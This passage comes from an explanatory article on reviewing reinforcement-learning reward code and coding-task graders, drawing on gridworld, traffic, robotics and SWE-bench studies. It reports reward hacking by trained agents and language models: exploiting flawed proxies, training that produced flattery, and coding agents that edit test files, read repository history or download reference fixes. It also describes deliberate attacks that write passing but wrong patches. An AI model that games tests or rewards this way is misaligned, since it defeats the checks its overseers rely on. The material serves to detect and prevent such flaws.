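| Picks up the parcel and keeps it | 100 | 1 − 10 = −9 |
| Never picks up the parcel | 100 | −10 |

The returns are in the same order, so all six pairs agree and the coefficient is 1. But a robot that repeatedly picks up the parcel and puts it down collects the pickup reward 50 times, for a return of 50 − 10 = 40, more than four times the return for a quick delivery.

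If the reviewer adds this behavior to the set and ranks it last, four of the ten pairs disagree and the coefficient falls to 0.2. The drop would be smaller in a larger set. If the person and the code agree completely on n trajectories, adding one that the person ranks last and the code ranks first gives a coefficient of

(n − 3)/(n + 1)

With 12 trajectories in agreement, the coefficient is 0.69, higher than the default Lunar Lander reward's. With 100, it is 0.96. A reviewer who looks only at this number could therefore approve the code even though the set contains the exploit. It is safer to check each disagreement, starting with any unwanted behavior that has a higher return than the intended behavior.

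CARD's 80 percent threshold has the same weakness. The two deliveries average 0.45 and 0.175 per step, and the robot that keeps picking up the parcel averages 0.4. The two successes and three failures form six pairs, and the function misorders only one, by scoring the slow delivery below the repeated pickups. It therefore passes with 83 percent of pairs correct. A stricter check that requires every success to outscore every failure would reject it.

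A system like CARD may have no example of the exploit, because its stored trajectories come from agents trained on earlier reward functions. If the latest revision introduced the pickup reward, no earlier agent was rewarded for repeatedly picking up the parcel.

### Choosing the examples

Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing trajectories that show clearly different kinds of behavior. For Hungry Thirsty, they took four trajectories from each of three groups, with low, medium and high scores on the task metric. To test how many examples are enough, they scored 54 reward functions with sets of different sizes and compared the results with scores from 1,200 trajectories.

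| Trajectories | Possible pairs | Average correlation with scores from 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 66 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 300 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.98 |

The correlation here is also Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.83 means that the rankings based on 12 trajectories and on 1,200 agreed on the order of about 91 percent of pairs of reward functions. That may be enough to tell a good function from a very bad one. However, the researchers sampled both sets the same way, so a behavior that their method rarely produces could be missing from both.

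Where the trajectories come from may therefore matter more than how many there are. Muslimani and colleagues suggest taking them from agents partly trained on different reward functions. But according to their appendix, the Hungry Thirsty examples came from agents partly trained on the task metric, which gives no reward for staying at the water. These agents may rarely show the behavior that a flawed reward function would encourage.

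All these trajectories also started from the same position, with food and water in the same adjacent corners, because shaping can change the coefficient when starting states differ. A set like this could easily miss the flaw in P23's function, which fails only when food and water are far apart. A reviewer can avoid this by collecting trajectories from several layouts and having the expert rank them separately within each layout. The program can compute the coefficient without a comparison for every pair, so it can combine the pairs from all the layouts.

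A reviewer should also add examples of bad behavior, starting with the unwanted behaviors listed in the previous section. Scripts can often produce these without training an agent. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used scripts to make a simulated humanoid hop while facing backward and rock in place. On walking and crawling tasks, these scripts earned about as much of the benchmark's own reward as policies that had learned to score well.

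The people who rank the trajectories need to see what makes one better than another. In the same study, two researchers rated videos of trained robots on how fully they completed their tasks. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark scores at 0.78 for a set of simple robot-arm tasks, but at only 0.36 for tasks in which a robot assists a person, where success can depend on contact force. One robot that was supposed to scratch an itch pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. An expert who ranks such clips by eye could put this one near the top, and reward code that ignores force would then match that ranking. Showing the force next to the video would help, but only if someone has thought to measure it.

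## What the code does not show: the environment, the learning algorithm and unmeasured effects

Two teams can train agents on identical reward code and get different behavior. For a given reward code, the environment's rules determine which policy earns the highest return, so moving the food and water in Hungry Thirsty can change the optimal policy. The learning algorithm determines whether the agent finds that policy. Someone reading only the reward code can't see the environment's rules or the learning algorithm, or any harm that the code doesn't measure.

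### One reward function, several learning contexts

Alongside their study of experts, Booth and colleagues tested whether a reward function that works in one learning context also works in others. They gave each of the four numbers in a Hungry Thirsty reward function one of nine values between −1 and 1. After they removed functions that obviously favor staying at the water, 5,196 were left.

The researchers trained ten agents on each function with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the return from each action in each state. A function's score was the average number of steps its agents spent without hunger over all 2,000 training episodes. They then changed the discount factor or the *learning rate*, which sets how much each new experience changes the agent's estimates, and repeated the experiment.

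In a second experiment, the researchers trained agents for 5,000 episodes with four algorithms: Q-learning, DDQN, A2C and PPO. This took much longer, so they used only 107 reward functions that participants had tried in the expert study and that were valid in the easier placements.

If good reward functions were good in every context, the rankings would be similar. Kendall's tau, the measure of agreement from the previous section, was close to zero for most comparisons:

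| Contexts compared | Functions | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| The other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.12 means two rankings agree on the order of 56 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for unrelated rankings.

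In 1,000 further runs with the function [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], agents averaged about 47 of 200 steps without hunger with a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 6 with 0.99. Adding 1 to every reward turns this function into [0, 0, 0, 1.1], which rewards the agent only for being neither hungry nor thirsty. A reviewer would therefore have good reason to approve the original function, and the poor result at 0.99 probably comes from the learning process. One possible reason is that an endless run of −1 is worth −100 with a discount factor of 0.99 but only −5 with 0.8. An agent whose estimates start near zero must therefore revise them much more at 0.99 before it can tell useful actions from useless ones.

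The best function at 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which is the task metric multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05. It scored higher than [0, 0, 1, 1], which was also in the pool and has the same optimal policies. With ten agents per function, the difference may be noise.

The reward function [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] worked with DDQN and failed with A2C, but the gap appears smaller in repeat runs. In the 30 further runs, agents averaged about 28 steps per episode without hunger under DDQN, down from 46, and about 3 under A2C. The gap was likely to shrink somewhat because Booth and colleagues had chosen the function where it was largest.

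The correlations should be read with some caution. The scores cover all of training, so a function that produces an excellent policy late can rank below one that quickly produces a mediocre policy. With ten agents per function, chance also reorders functions with similar scores, which pulls the correlations toward zero. Results for the functions that the researchers retested with many more runs are stronger evidence than the rankings.

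A reviewer can deal with this by giving two verdicts, one on whether the optimal policy is the intended behavior and one on whether the planned algorithm is likely to learn it. If the team later changes the algorithm or the learning rate, only the second verdict needs to be checked again. If the team changes the discount factor, both do. Booth and colleagues note that automated systems usually choose a reward function before tuning anything else, which may be worse than tuning everything together.

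### Eight programs that passed every check

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports success rates from 0 to 89 percent for policies trained with its eight button-pressing reward programs. The programs had passed only a basic check that the code parsed, defined a function of the expected form, used no forbidden names, and ran for one environment step within 60 seconds, returning finite numbers of the right shape.

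In some of their other experiments, the researchers used a program to check, before training, that each candidate reward function gave more reward to an expert script than to a policy acting at random. The check rejected none of roughly 600 candidates, and a search with it did no better than the same search without it. Almost any sensible reward function scores an expert above a random policy. The reviewer needs to distinguish functions that lead to success from those that lead to near misses, so the examples should include near misses.

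The range from 0 to 89 percent also depends on the learning algorithm. The researchers chose PPO with standard settings and a small training budget because a stronger learner solves several of these tasks "under almost any reasonable reward." A stronger learner might have done better with some of the eight functions. Each function had only one training run, so chance may account for part of the range.

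Comparing a generated function with one that people already trust does not solve the problem either. Each environment in this study came with a *reference reward*, written by people and hidden from the language model. The researchers measured how far generated functions were from it using EPIC, a distance that first removes the effect of potential-based shaping. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a sample of moves, and converts it to a distance:

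D = √[(1 − ρ)/2]

A distance of 0 means two reward functions have the same optimal policies, and unrelated functions score about 0.7. On ten robot-arm tasks, the best functions from three of the four systems tested were about 0.2 from the reference reward, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.92. Yet distance had almost no relation to how well the trained policies performed, with a rank correlation of −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and 0.08 on a set of simpler simulated robots.

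Revision didn't bring the functions closer to the reference reward. Over five rounds on the robot-arm tasks, the distance fell significantly in one of 40 combinations of system and task, and rose in ten.

The lack of correlation is less surprising because most of these functions were already close to the reference, which leaves little variation to explain the scores. The researchers also measured distance on moves made by a competent policy. Two functions can agree almost perfectly on those moves and still differ in the rewards they give an unskilled policy, or in parts of the environment that a competent policy never visits. A reviewer who compares new code with a trusted version should therefore also calculate both rewards for failed and half-finished attempts.

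### Harm that barely changes the return

Reference rewards have flaws too. The walking and crawling rewards in HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, multiply terms for posture, speed and low effort. As *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* summarizes them, they have no term for which way the body faces or how the legs move. This left room for the scripted hopping and rocking that scored so well.

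The learned policies also moved strangely. The researchers filmed 67 of them. Nine earned more than 75 percent of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. But low-scoring policies looked just as unnatural, since 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings for this benchmark were the lowest possible.

The robot that pressed dangerously hard on a patient's arm is a different case, because the benchmark's reference reward does include a term for contact force. A reviewer using a checklist would have marked force as covered. Yet the policy scored well on the reference reward and poorly on the benchmark's separate reward based on human preferences.

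Adding up rewards over an episode can hide a brief danger. An episode in this benchmark lasts 1,000 steps, so if the robot presses dangerously hard for one step and loses all of that step's reward, the return falls by about 0.1 percent. A patient's injury depends on the highest force, not the average, so a reviewer should check whether the code limits the peak of each hazard. The code could do this with a large penalty above a safe limit, or by ending the episode there with a low return.

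Two of the paper's authors rated 257 clips between them. They did not know which system had produced each clip, but they knew the purpose of the study. When both rated the same clip, their scores correlated at 0.83 for whether the robot completed the task and 0.54 for whether it moved naturally. They gave low naturalness ratings to 11 of the 75 clips they rated high on completion. These ratings show that high-scoring policies can behave in ways almost anyone would reject, but two raters are too few to estimate how often this happens.

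Watching the clips also revealed faults outside the reward code. Some camera angles hid the result that mattered, and some task descriptions were inaccurate. Since the language model works from the description, a reviewer should read it together with the code.

### When a more capable agent finds the flaw

A reward function can also work well with one agent and fail with a better one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) by writing nine flawed reward functions for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on these flawed functions, called *proxy rewards*, and scored them on the true rewards. The largest agent's neural network was between a hundred and ten thousand times the size of the smallest, depending on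 the task.

Some proxies gave a term the wrong weight, some measured a concept the wrong way, and some measured the right thing in only part of the environment. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents did worse on the true reward. In four of those five, the drop was sudden and came with a change in behavior, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*.

In one task, cars joined a highway from a ramp. The true goal was a short average journey time, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Large networks stopped their car on the ramp, so traffic on the highway never had to slow down.

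Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges and all ten travel at 20 meters per second, the average speed is 20. If it stops and the other nine travel at 25, the average rises to 22.5, even though the stopped car's passenger never arrives. A reviewer who thought to compare the two behaviors could catch this flaw on paper, but a test with a small network would have suggested that the reward function was fine.

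The COVID proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before there were clear signs of infection, and so kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. This policy scored very well on the terms in the code, but it is open to objection over public consent, which no term measured.

Ranked examples may not reveal such flaws either. Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 trajectories and found it strongly positive in most cases, including some where agents exploited the proxy. The correlation was higher for agents at the start of training than for fully trained ones. Test trajectories from agents at the start of training can therefore make a reward function look better than it is.

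Sometimes the flaw is in the simulator, where reviewers can't find it by reading the reward code. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving without shooting, and larger networks did well on both the proxy and the game score. But some agents earned a high reward for doing nothing, because they found a bug that held the plane at the start of the level while the clock kept running.

The researchers chose the nine flaws, so five failures in nine is not an estimate of how common such failures are in practice. They mainly measured capability by network size, and note that larger models are not always more capable. Still, they saw similar declines when they trained agents for longer or let them choose actions more precisely.

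They also tested automatic alarms that compared a new policy's actions with those of a trusted one. Each alarm they reported did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of five tasks.

In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), Claude Opus 5 wrote the reward functions and, in some systems, judged videos of the trained policies. On a scale from 0 to 1, its ratings of high-scoring policies differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. On low-scoring policies it matched the humans. An automated judge may therefore be least reliable for the policies a team is most likely to use. The researchers expect the gap between scores and natural behavior to widen as reward design systems improve, but their experiments did not test this.

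### Looking for exploits before the full run

Reviewers can search for an exploit before the full training run, and the cheapest methods don't require training at all.

A reviewer can solve a small model exactly. The 4 × 4 version of Hungry Thirsty has 64 states, since the agent can be in 16 places and four conditions of hunger and thirst. Value iteration can find the best policy for each of the 12 placements of food and water with very little computing. It covers every possible behavior, including those the reviewer never imagined. It also shows what a perfectly capable agent would do, so a late phase transition can't surprise the reviewer.

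Most real tasks have too many states to solve exactly. A robot arm with seven joints and ten positions per joint has ten million configurations, and allowing ten speeds per joint raises that to 100 trillion states. The reviewer then has to solve a simplified version, which can miss flaws that depend on the details it leaves out. A toy highway with a few cars would probably reveal the car that stops on the ramp, but a toy version of Riverraid wouldn't contain the simulator's bug. Even an exact solution doesn't show whether an algorithm will learn the best policy.

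A reviewer can test reward code by writing a script that performs an unwanted behavior, as the researchers did with the hopping humanoid, and calculating its reward. If the script gets more reward than the intended behavior can, the reward function is flawed, whatever learning algorithm the team uses. If it gets less, the reviewer has ruled out only that script, and a more skillful version of the same behavior might still get more. The test mainly requires time from someone who knows the simulator well enough to control it. Engineers can test the graders of coding models in much the same way.

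Training a small agent as a trial run can find exploits that nobody thought to script, and it also tests whether the reward is learnable. The computing totals in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* work out to roughly nine minutes per policy on eight processor cores for the robot-arm tasks, and about 35 minutes on an H200, a data-center graphics processor, for the humanoid.

Feedback from such runs seems to help most on difficult tasks. When the researchers let Eureka test 16 candidates on each of the ten robot-arm tasks, writing all 16 at once without feedback gave the worst results on three tasks and made little difference on the other seven.

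A trial run may stop too soon to reveal a flaw in the reward. In one of the Riverraid experiments by Pan and colleagues, the proxy and the true reward rose together early in training, and the true reward fell only later. A trial that ended before the fall would have falsely reassured a reviewer. A reviewer can trust a failure in a trial run more than a success, particularly if the final agent will be larger or train for longer.

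Trial runs are also where review starts to become training. An exact solution or a successful script reveals something about the reward function in its environment, regardless of the algorithm, but a trial run tests the function together with one algorithm and its settings. A reviewer who adjusts a weight because of what the agent did and then trains another agent is designing by trial and error, and may fit the function to the trial algorithm, as many of the experts in Hungry Thirsty did.

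It would help if the reviewer wrote down in advance which behaviors count as failure and ran each candidate reward function only once. The reviewer can then send a failed function back to its author with the returns that explain the failure, instead of adjusting it until the trial agent behaves as intended.

### Reading a reward function as evidence

All these searches need an environment to run in, and the reward function's designer may have considered only a few. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating the written function as evidence of what its designer wanted in those environments, not as a complete definition of it.

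The paper's example is a robot that has to reach a target across grass and dirt. The designer wants it to keep off the grass, tests it only where the ground is grass or dirt, and never considers lava. When the robot is deployed, it encounters lava and drives in, because the reward includes no penalty for it.

The method starts by assuming that designers tend to write functions that work well in the environments they are looking at. If w is the function the designer wrote, w\* is what they really wanted and M is the training environment, the assumption is

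P(w | w\*, M) ∝ exp[β × (true return of the behavior that w produces in M)]

The true return is measured under w\*, and β represents the designer's competence. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w\* given w, the written reward function. In an environment without lava, a function that ignores lava and one that penalizes it heavily lead to the same behavior, so the robot cannot tell from the written function which one the designer intended.

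The robot can then plan cautiously. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1, and driving over two squares of lava saves four steps. The penalty for lava might be either 0 or 10 per square. A robot that follows the written function literally crosses the lava to save 4. A robot that plans for the worse possibility goes around, because the lava could carry a total penalty of 20.

This caution has drawbacks. The robot judges how likely the designer was to write a given function by comparing the behavior that function produces with what other functions would have produced. Each comparison involves solving a planning problem, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximations. A cautious robot may also avoid new things that are harmless. The method assumes that the function worked reasonably well where the designer tested it. The Hungry Thirsty function that makes the agent drink forever would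 mislead the method, because it fails even in its author's own gridworld.

Reviewers can borrow an idea from inverse reward design, although the method itself changes how a robot uses reward code, not how people review it. They can ask which environments the author had in mind and look for quantities that never varied there. The weights on those quantities are guesses, including the zero weights on any the author left out.

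### Designing for one environment at a time

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* uses the same inference to combine reward functions written separately for each environment. In one of its two main experiments, 30 people set reward weights for five gridworlds, both separately and jointly. In the other, 60 people did the same for a robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase.

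Across both experiments, people who worked on one environment at a time took 51.4 percent less time on average and rated the process 84.6 percent higher for ease of use. The resulting reward functions had 69.8 percent less regret in new environments.

In follow-up experiments with other gridworlds, the advantage was smaller: working separately took 25.7 percent less time and produced 43.6 percent less regret. It helped most when each gridworld contained three or four of the five types of terrain. It made little difference with two types, because the problem was already easy, or with all five, because people had to weigh them all at once. The saving in time was clear with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine.

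The participants, recruited online, could see the path they were supposed to produce and simulate the effect of their weights. A reviewer reading code has neither advantage unless someone supplies a fast planner and a description of correct behavior for each environment.

The follow-up experiments use the concept of an environment's *feasible set*, which contains every reward function that produces the intended behavior there. A sound function has to belong to the feasible set of every environment the agent will meet. P23's function for Hungry Thirsty fails this test because it produces the intended behavior only in the easier placements.

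People worked faster in environments with large feasible sets, where many reward functions produce the right behavior, but the functions they wrote did worse in other environments. Success in an environment that many functions would pass is weak evidence that a function is correct, so a reviewer learns more from an environment that few would pass.

### Choosing environments that expose failure

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) automates the search for such environments. Its program keeps a sample of 500 reward functions that the designer might intend, given the reward function written so far. It examines 64 possible environments and proposes the one that should narrow the sample most. The designer revises the reward function so that it also works there, and the program updates the sample.

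He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that had to move into the left lane of a highway with two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward was a weighted sum of six terms. Different starting positions gave about 274,000 environments, far more than a person could inspect. Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' institution designed reward functions using environments the program suggested, environments chosen at random, and environments that looked hardest because the cars and cones were closest.

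The program's suggestions led to the fewest violations, on average, of seven rules against faults such as colliding, leaving the road and driving too fast. The environments that looked hardest tended to repeat difficulties that earlier versions of the reward function already handled. In one environment, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles.

Several of the proposed environments that experts rated as the clearest failures broke none of the seven rules. In three of them, the car narrowly avoided a collision. A search for only rule violations would have missed these cases.

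The program can propose only environments that someone has included in its set, so it could not have warned the designer about lava. It also needs a simulator or another model of how the world responds. Each proposal requires solving 500 × 64 = 32,000 planning problems. This took about four minutes, because the simulated car was simple enough for the computer to plan hundreds of trajectories at once.

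For a task that requires reinforcement learning, solving each of those problems would require a training run. At nine minutes per run, a single proposal would take 200 days on one machine. He and Dragan call this intractable and leave open how to combine their method efficiently with reinforcement learning.

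## Reviewing the graders that train language models

Checking a reward function is much easier when the task is writing code. A reviewer who suspects that a grader would reward a bad solution can write that solution and run the grader on it, without training anything. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents on tasks from real software projects, and grading one attempt took a median of about four seconds. Reading the graders is slower, because the training set had 2,699 tasks, each with its own tests. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each task would need about 450 hours.

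### How tests become a reward

A coding task gives the agent a description of a problem and a copy of the software that has it. The agent's edits to the code form a *patch*, which the grader checks by running tests that the agent has not seen. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how this works in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports. Some of the tests fail on the original code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others pass on the original code and are run again to check that the patch has not broken anything else. The tests come from the change that the project's developers made, known as the *reference patch*.

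Du and colleagues use the same kind of grader for training. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails, so the tests are the reward code.

Suppose a user reports that a function called `median` returns the wrong value for lists with an even number of entries, and the hidden test is:

```python
def test_median():
    assert median([3, 1]) == 2
    with raises(ValueError, match="no data"):
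        median([])
```

The first check accepts some wrong solutions. A patch that averages the whole list whenever its length is even correctly returns 2 for [3, 1] but returns 4 for [1, 2, 3, 10], whose median is 2.5. The second check rejects some correct solutions. A patch that fixes the bug but gives the error message "list is empty" fails, even though the bug report doesn't mention empty lists.

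These two errors affect training differently. In their main runs, Du and colleagues have the agent try each task eight times and compare each reward r with the average for that task:

A = (r − r̄) / s

Here r̄ is the average of the eight rewards and s is their standard deviation. Training makes an attempt more likely if its A is positive and less likely if it is negative. If four of the eight patches pass, each passing patch gets about +1 and each failing patch about −1. A patch that averages the whole list gets the same +1 as a correct one, and a correct patch with the wrong error message gets −1.

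If all eight rewards are equal, every A is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. A grader that rejects every solution therefore wastes computing time, while a grader that accepts a particular wrong solution trains the agent to write it.

### A flipped sign and other plain errors

The best-known coding error in a reward dates from 2019, when OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write text that people would rate highly. The training score combined a predicted rating, r, with a penalty for drifting away from ordinary language:

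R = r − β × KL

KL measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of the original model, and β sets the weight of the KL penalty. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that reorganizing the code introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually produce gibberish, because negating the whole score, r − β × KL, gives −r + β × KL, which rewards the model for drifting. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. Presumably the two flips canceled for that term and left −r − β × KL.

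The model was therefore trained to earn the lowest possible ratings while still writing fluent English. OpenAI had told its raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only when training had finished.

A careful reader might have caught the wrong sign, but two wrong signs in different places can look consistent. An easier check would have been to score one text that people liked and one they hated, and see which scored higher.

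Code review could not have caught a different problem in the same project. For summaries, the raters preferred sentences copied wholesale from the source, and OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) notes that the models learned to copy.

In 2025, OpenAI disclosed a problem with a GPT-4o update that had added a weighted reward term based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to the summary in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, this term overpowered the main rewards, and the model became so flattering that it praised a user for claiming to be God. Expert testers had said that the model felt off, but the standard benchmarks looked good and no test measured flattery. Someone reading the reward code could have seen the new term, but not how strongly it would affect the model's behavior.

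The reward sometimes collapses even though neither the tests nor the agent has changed. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, the average reward on validation tasks fell from 0.556 to 0.150. Only 60 of the 172 attempts reached the grader, because the software environment failed to set up properly for the rest.

### How well 93 developers screened SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified is a natural test of how well people screen graders by reading them. In 2024, OpenAI had 93 experienced Python developers check 1,699 SWE-bench problems. The developers first had to pass a test based on 50 problems that OpenAI's engineers had labeled carefully. Three developers then rated each problem from 0 to 3 on how vague its description was and how likely its tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a problem if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale or reported another major fault.

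The developers found potentially unfair tests in 61.1 percent of the problems and vague descriptions in 38.3 percent. One SWE-bench problem is described only as the software ignoring a setting called `copy`, but the test requires a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers agreed on in a discussion the agent can't see. OpenAI removed 68.3 percent of the problems and chose 500 of the remaining 540 or so.

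OpenAI returned to this set in February 2026. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. Another team rechecked every fault they reported. The result was that 59.4 percent of the 138 problems, or 82, had serious flaws in the tests or the description:

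| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests check features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one of these problems, the test file imports a function called `get_annotation`. The reference patch creates that function, but the description never mentions it, so a correct solution that uses another name fails at once. The import is a single line, yet none of the three developers who read this problem in 2024 rated it as a serious fault. One likely reason is that the tests match the reference patch, so a reader has to imagine a different correct solution to see the flaw.

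The 59.4 percent figure applies only to problems that OpenAI selected because a strong model often failed them. Bad tests can cause such failures. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 16.4 percent of the benchmark's 500 problems would be flawed. Epoch AI, a research organization, had earlier described the benchmark's error rate as relatively low, which could be true of the whole set even though most of its hardest quarter is flawed.

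These figures give a rough upper limit on the share of flawed problems that the 2024 screening caught. If the 500 problems are typical of those that passed, at least 88 flawed ones passed. Even if all of the roughly 1,160 removed problems were flawed, the developers caught no more than 93 percent. The true figure is probably lower, because OpenAI expected its strict rule to remove some sound problems too. The screening still did much better than the 38 percent estimated earlier for a single reader of Hungry Thirsty functions, but OpenAI needed three readers per problem and had to discard two-thirds of the problems.

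Neither review provides much evidence about tests that accept wrong solutions. In the 2024 review, developers rated whether tests would reject valid solutions, and they could report tests that were easy to cheat only in a comment box. The 2026 audit started from problems that a model failed, so it would rarely have included a test that was too easy to pass.

SWE-bench Verified is also a benchmark, not a training set. A test that rejects correct work makes a benchmark score too low. In training, the same test can penalize good solutions and reward a model for remembering details that the problem description doesn't make clear. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't clearly specify, which the model had apparently learned about from the software's release notes.

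### Reading the tests and running agents against them

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, as a replacement. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were also broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) later repaired the same tasks and compared two ways of finding flaws. In the first, a language model compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference patch, without running anything, and a person reviewed the results. This identified 161 suspect tasks. In the second, four combinations of model and software attempted every task, and a language model judged whether the agent or the task was at fault for each failure. This identified 54 suspect tasks, 39 of which the first method had missed.

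Dan and colleagues illustrate the second method with a task about listing the applications on a Mac, which may have been one of the 39. The instructions said to use the name of the application's folder if no other name was available. Two of the agents did so and reported `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample` because the reference patch removes the ending. The instructions didn't mention removing it, though they look complete to someone who hasn't tried to follow them.

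Reviewers can find overly lenient tests by reading them, but not by studying failures, because a bad solution that passes doesn't count as a failure. In another task, the tests for a new cache covered only what happens when something goes wrong, so a patch would pass even if its storage function did nothing and its retrieval function always reported that there was no data.

Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing every suspect task. They followed the rule that if a test checks some behavior, the instructions have to state it. By the end of the project, Dan and colleagues had repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. They classified each of these 480 tasks by its main fault:

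| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading script or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The engineers corrected instructions but did not write new tests, so they discarded nearly all the tasks whose tests they judged too weak. Few of those tasks should have remained in the finished benchmark.

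### Attacking the tests

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, checked whether tests accept wrong solutions by trying to cheat them, starting with 49 problems from SWE-bench Verified. For each problem, Rajan gave a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, the bug report, the tests that a fix has to pass and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, and asked it for up to three patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan ran the 127 patches the model was most confident in, and 25 of them passed, on 14 problems.

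A patch that passes may be correct, so Rajan compared each passing patch with the reference patch. Five differed only in trivial details. For the other 20, a second model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Two matched the reference on every input, and 18 gave a different result on at least one. The tests for 11 problems, or 22.4 percent, accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference. One such patch changed the software's behavior only when one of two named tests was calling it.

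The result depends heavily on the attacker:

| Attacker | Shown part of the reference patch | Problems with a passing patch that behaves differently | Difference on an input that the bug report describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages over three runs. The last column is the stricter measure, because a patch can differ from the reference and still be a valid fix. The first attack cost $1.43 in model fees, and Rajan puts the cost of the execution checks on SWE-bench at $14.36.

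Rajan also read the 20 patches before running the scripts, and picked out the same two that behaved like the reference. This suggests that a person can judge a suspicious patch well with the correct one beside it, although one reader and 20 patches make a small test. Someone who reads only the tests has to imagine the suspicious patch.

Attacks on the repaired SWE-bench Pro suggest how hard this is. In a sample of 100 of its 642 remaining tasks, Sonnet 5.5 found a passing but wrong patch for 23, with only two attempts per task, one without seeing the tests and one after reading them. One task required a security option to reject untrusted arguments, but the patch rejected only the two that the tests used. If the sample is typical, about 150 of the 642 tasks have tests this weak. Dan and colleagues had listed weak tests as the main fault of only 34 tasks, so by this measure they found fewer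 than one in five of the tasks with weak tests.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to them. An attacker who has seen the tests can write a lookup table of the expected answers, which would pass almost any fixed set of tests. An agent in training normally doesn't see the tests, though it may produce a passing patch by chance and then learn to repeat it.

Rajan also examined solutions that developers had used to train a coding model called SWE-agent-LM-32B. The developers had kept each solution because it passed its tests, so the tests acted as the reward. Of the 873 solutions that Rajan could compare with the reference fix, 19.4 percent gave a different answer on an input that the bug report describes. Many of these differences were harmless, such as a change in the order of results. A language model reviewed them and classified 6.9 percent of the 873 solutions as wrong fixes, including one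 that removed security checks from a login service. The same procedure found 5.4 percent in a second training set and, with a stricter review, 2.3 percent in a third. No person checked these classifications, but two model reviewers agreed on 56 of the 60 wrong fixes in the first set.

The amount of harm such errors do is less clear. Rajan makes no claim about their effect on trained models, and cites a preregistered experiment on short programming problems in which leaky tests changed results on new problems by only 0.20 percentage points.

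### Flaws outside the test file

A reviewer can read every test correctly and still miss a flaw in the system that runs them. Du and colleagues list six failures that they found while developing their training system, and most of these arise outside the tests:

| Failure | How often, before defenses | Where a reviewer could find it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the project's history, which may contain the fix | 4.6–20.5% | Environment setup |
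| The agent downloads the reference fix | 1.9% | Network settings |
| The agent edits the test files | 2.4–19.4% | Grading script, if it doesn't restore the tests |
| The grader applies the reference patch itself | 2.5% | Grading script |
| The grader needs network access | Not measured | Grading script and network settings |
| The software is only partly built | Not measured | Environment setup |

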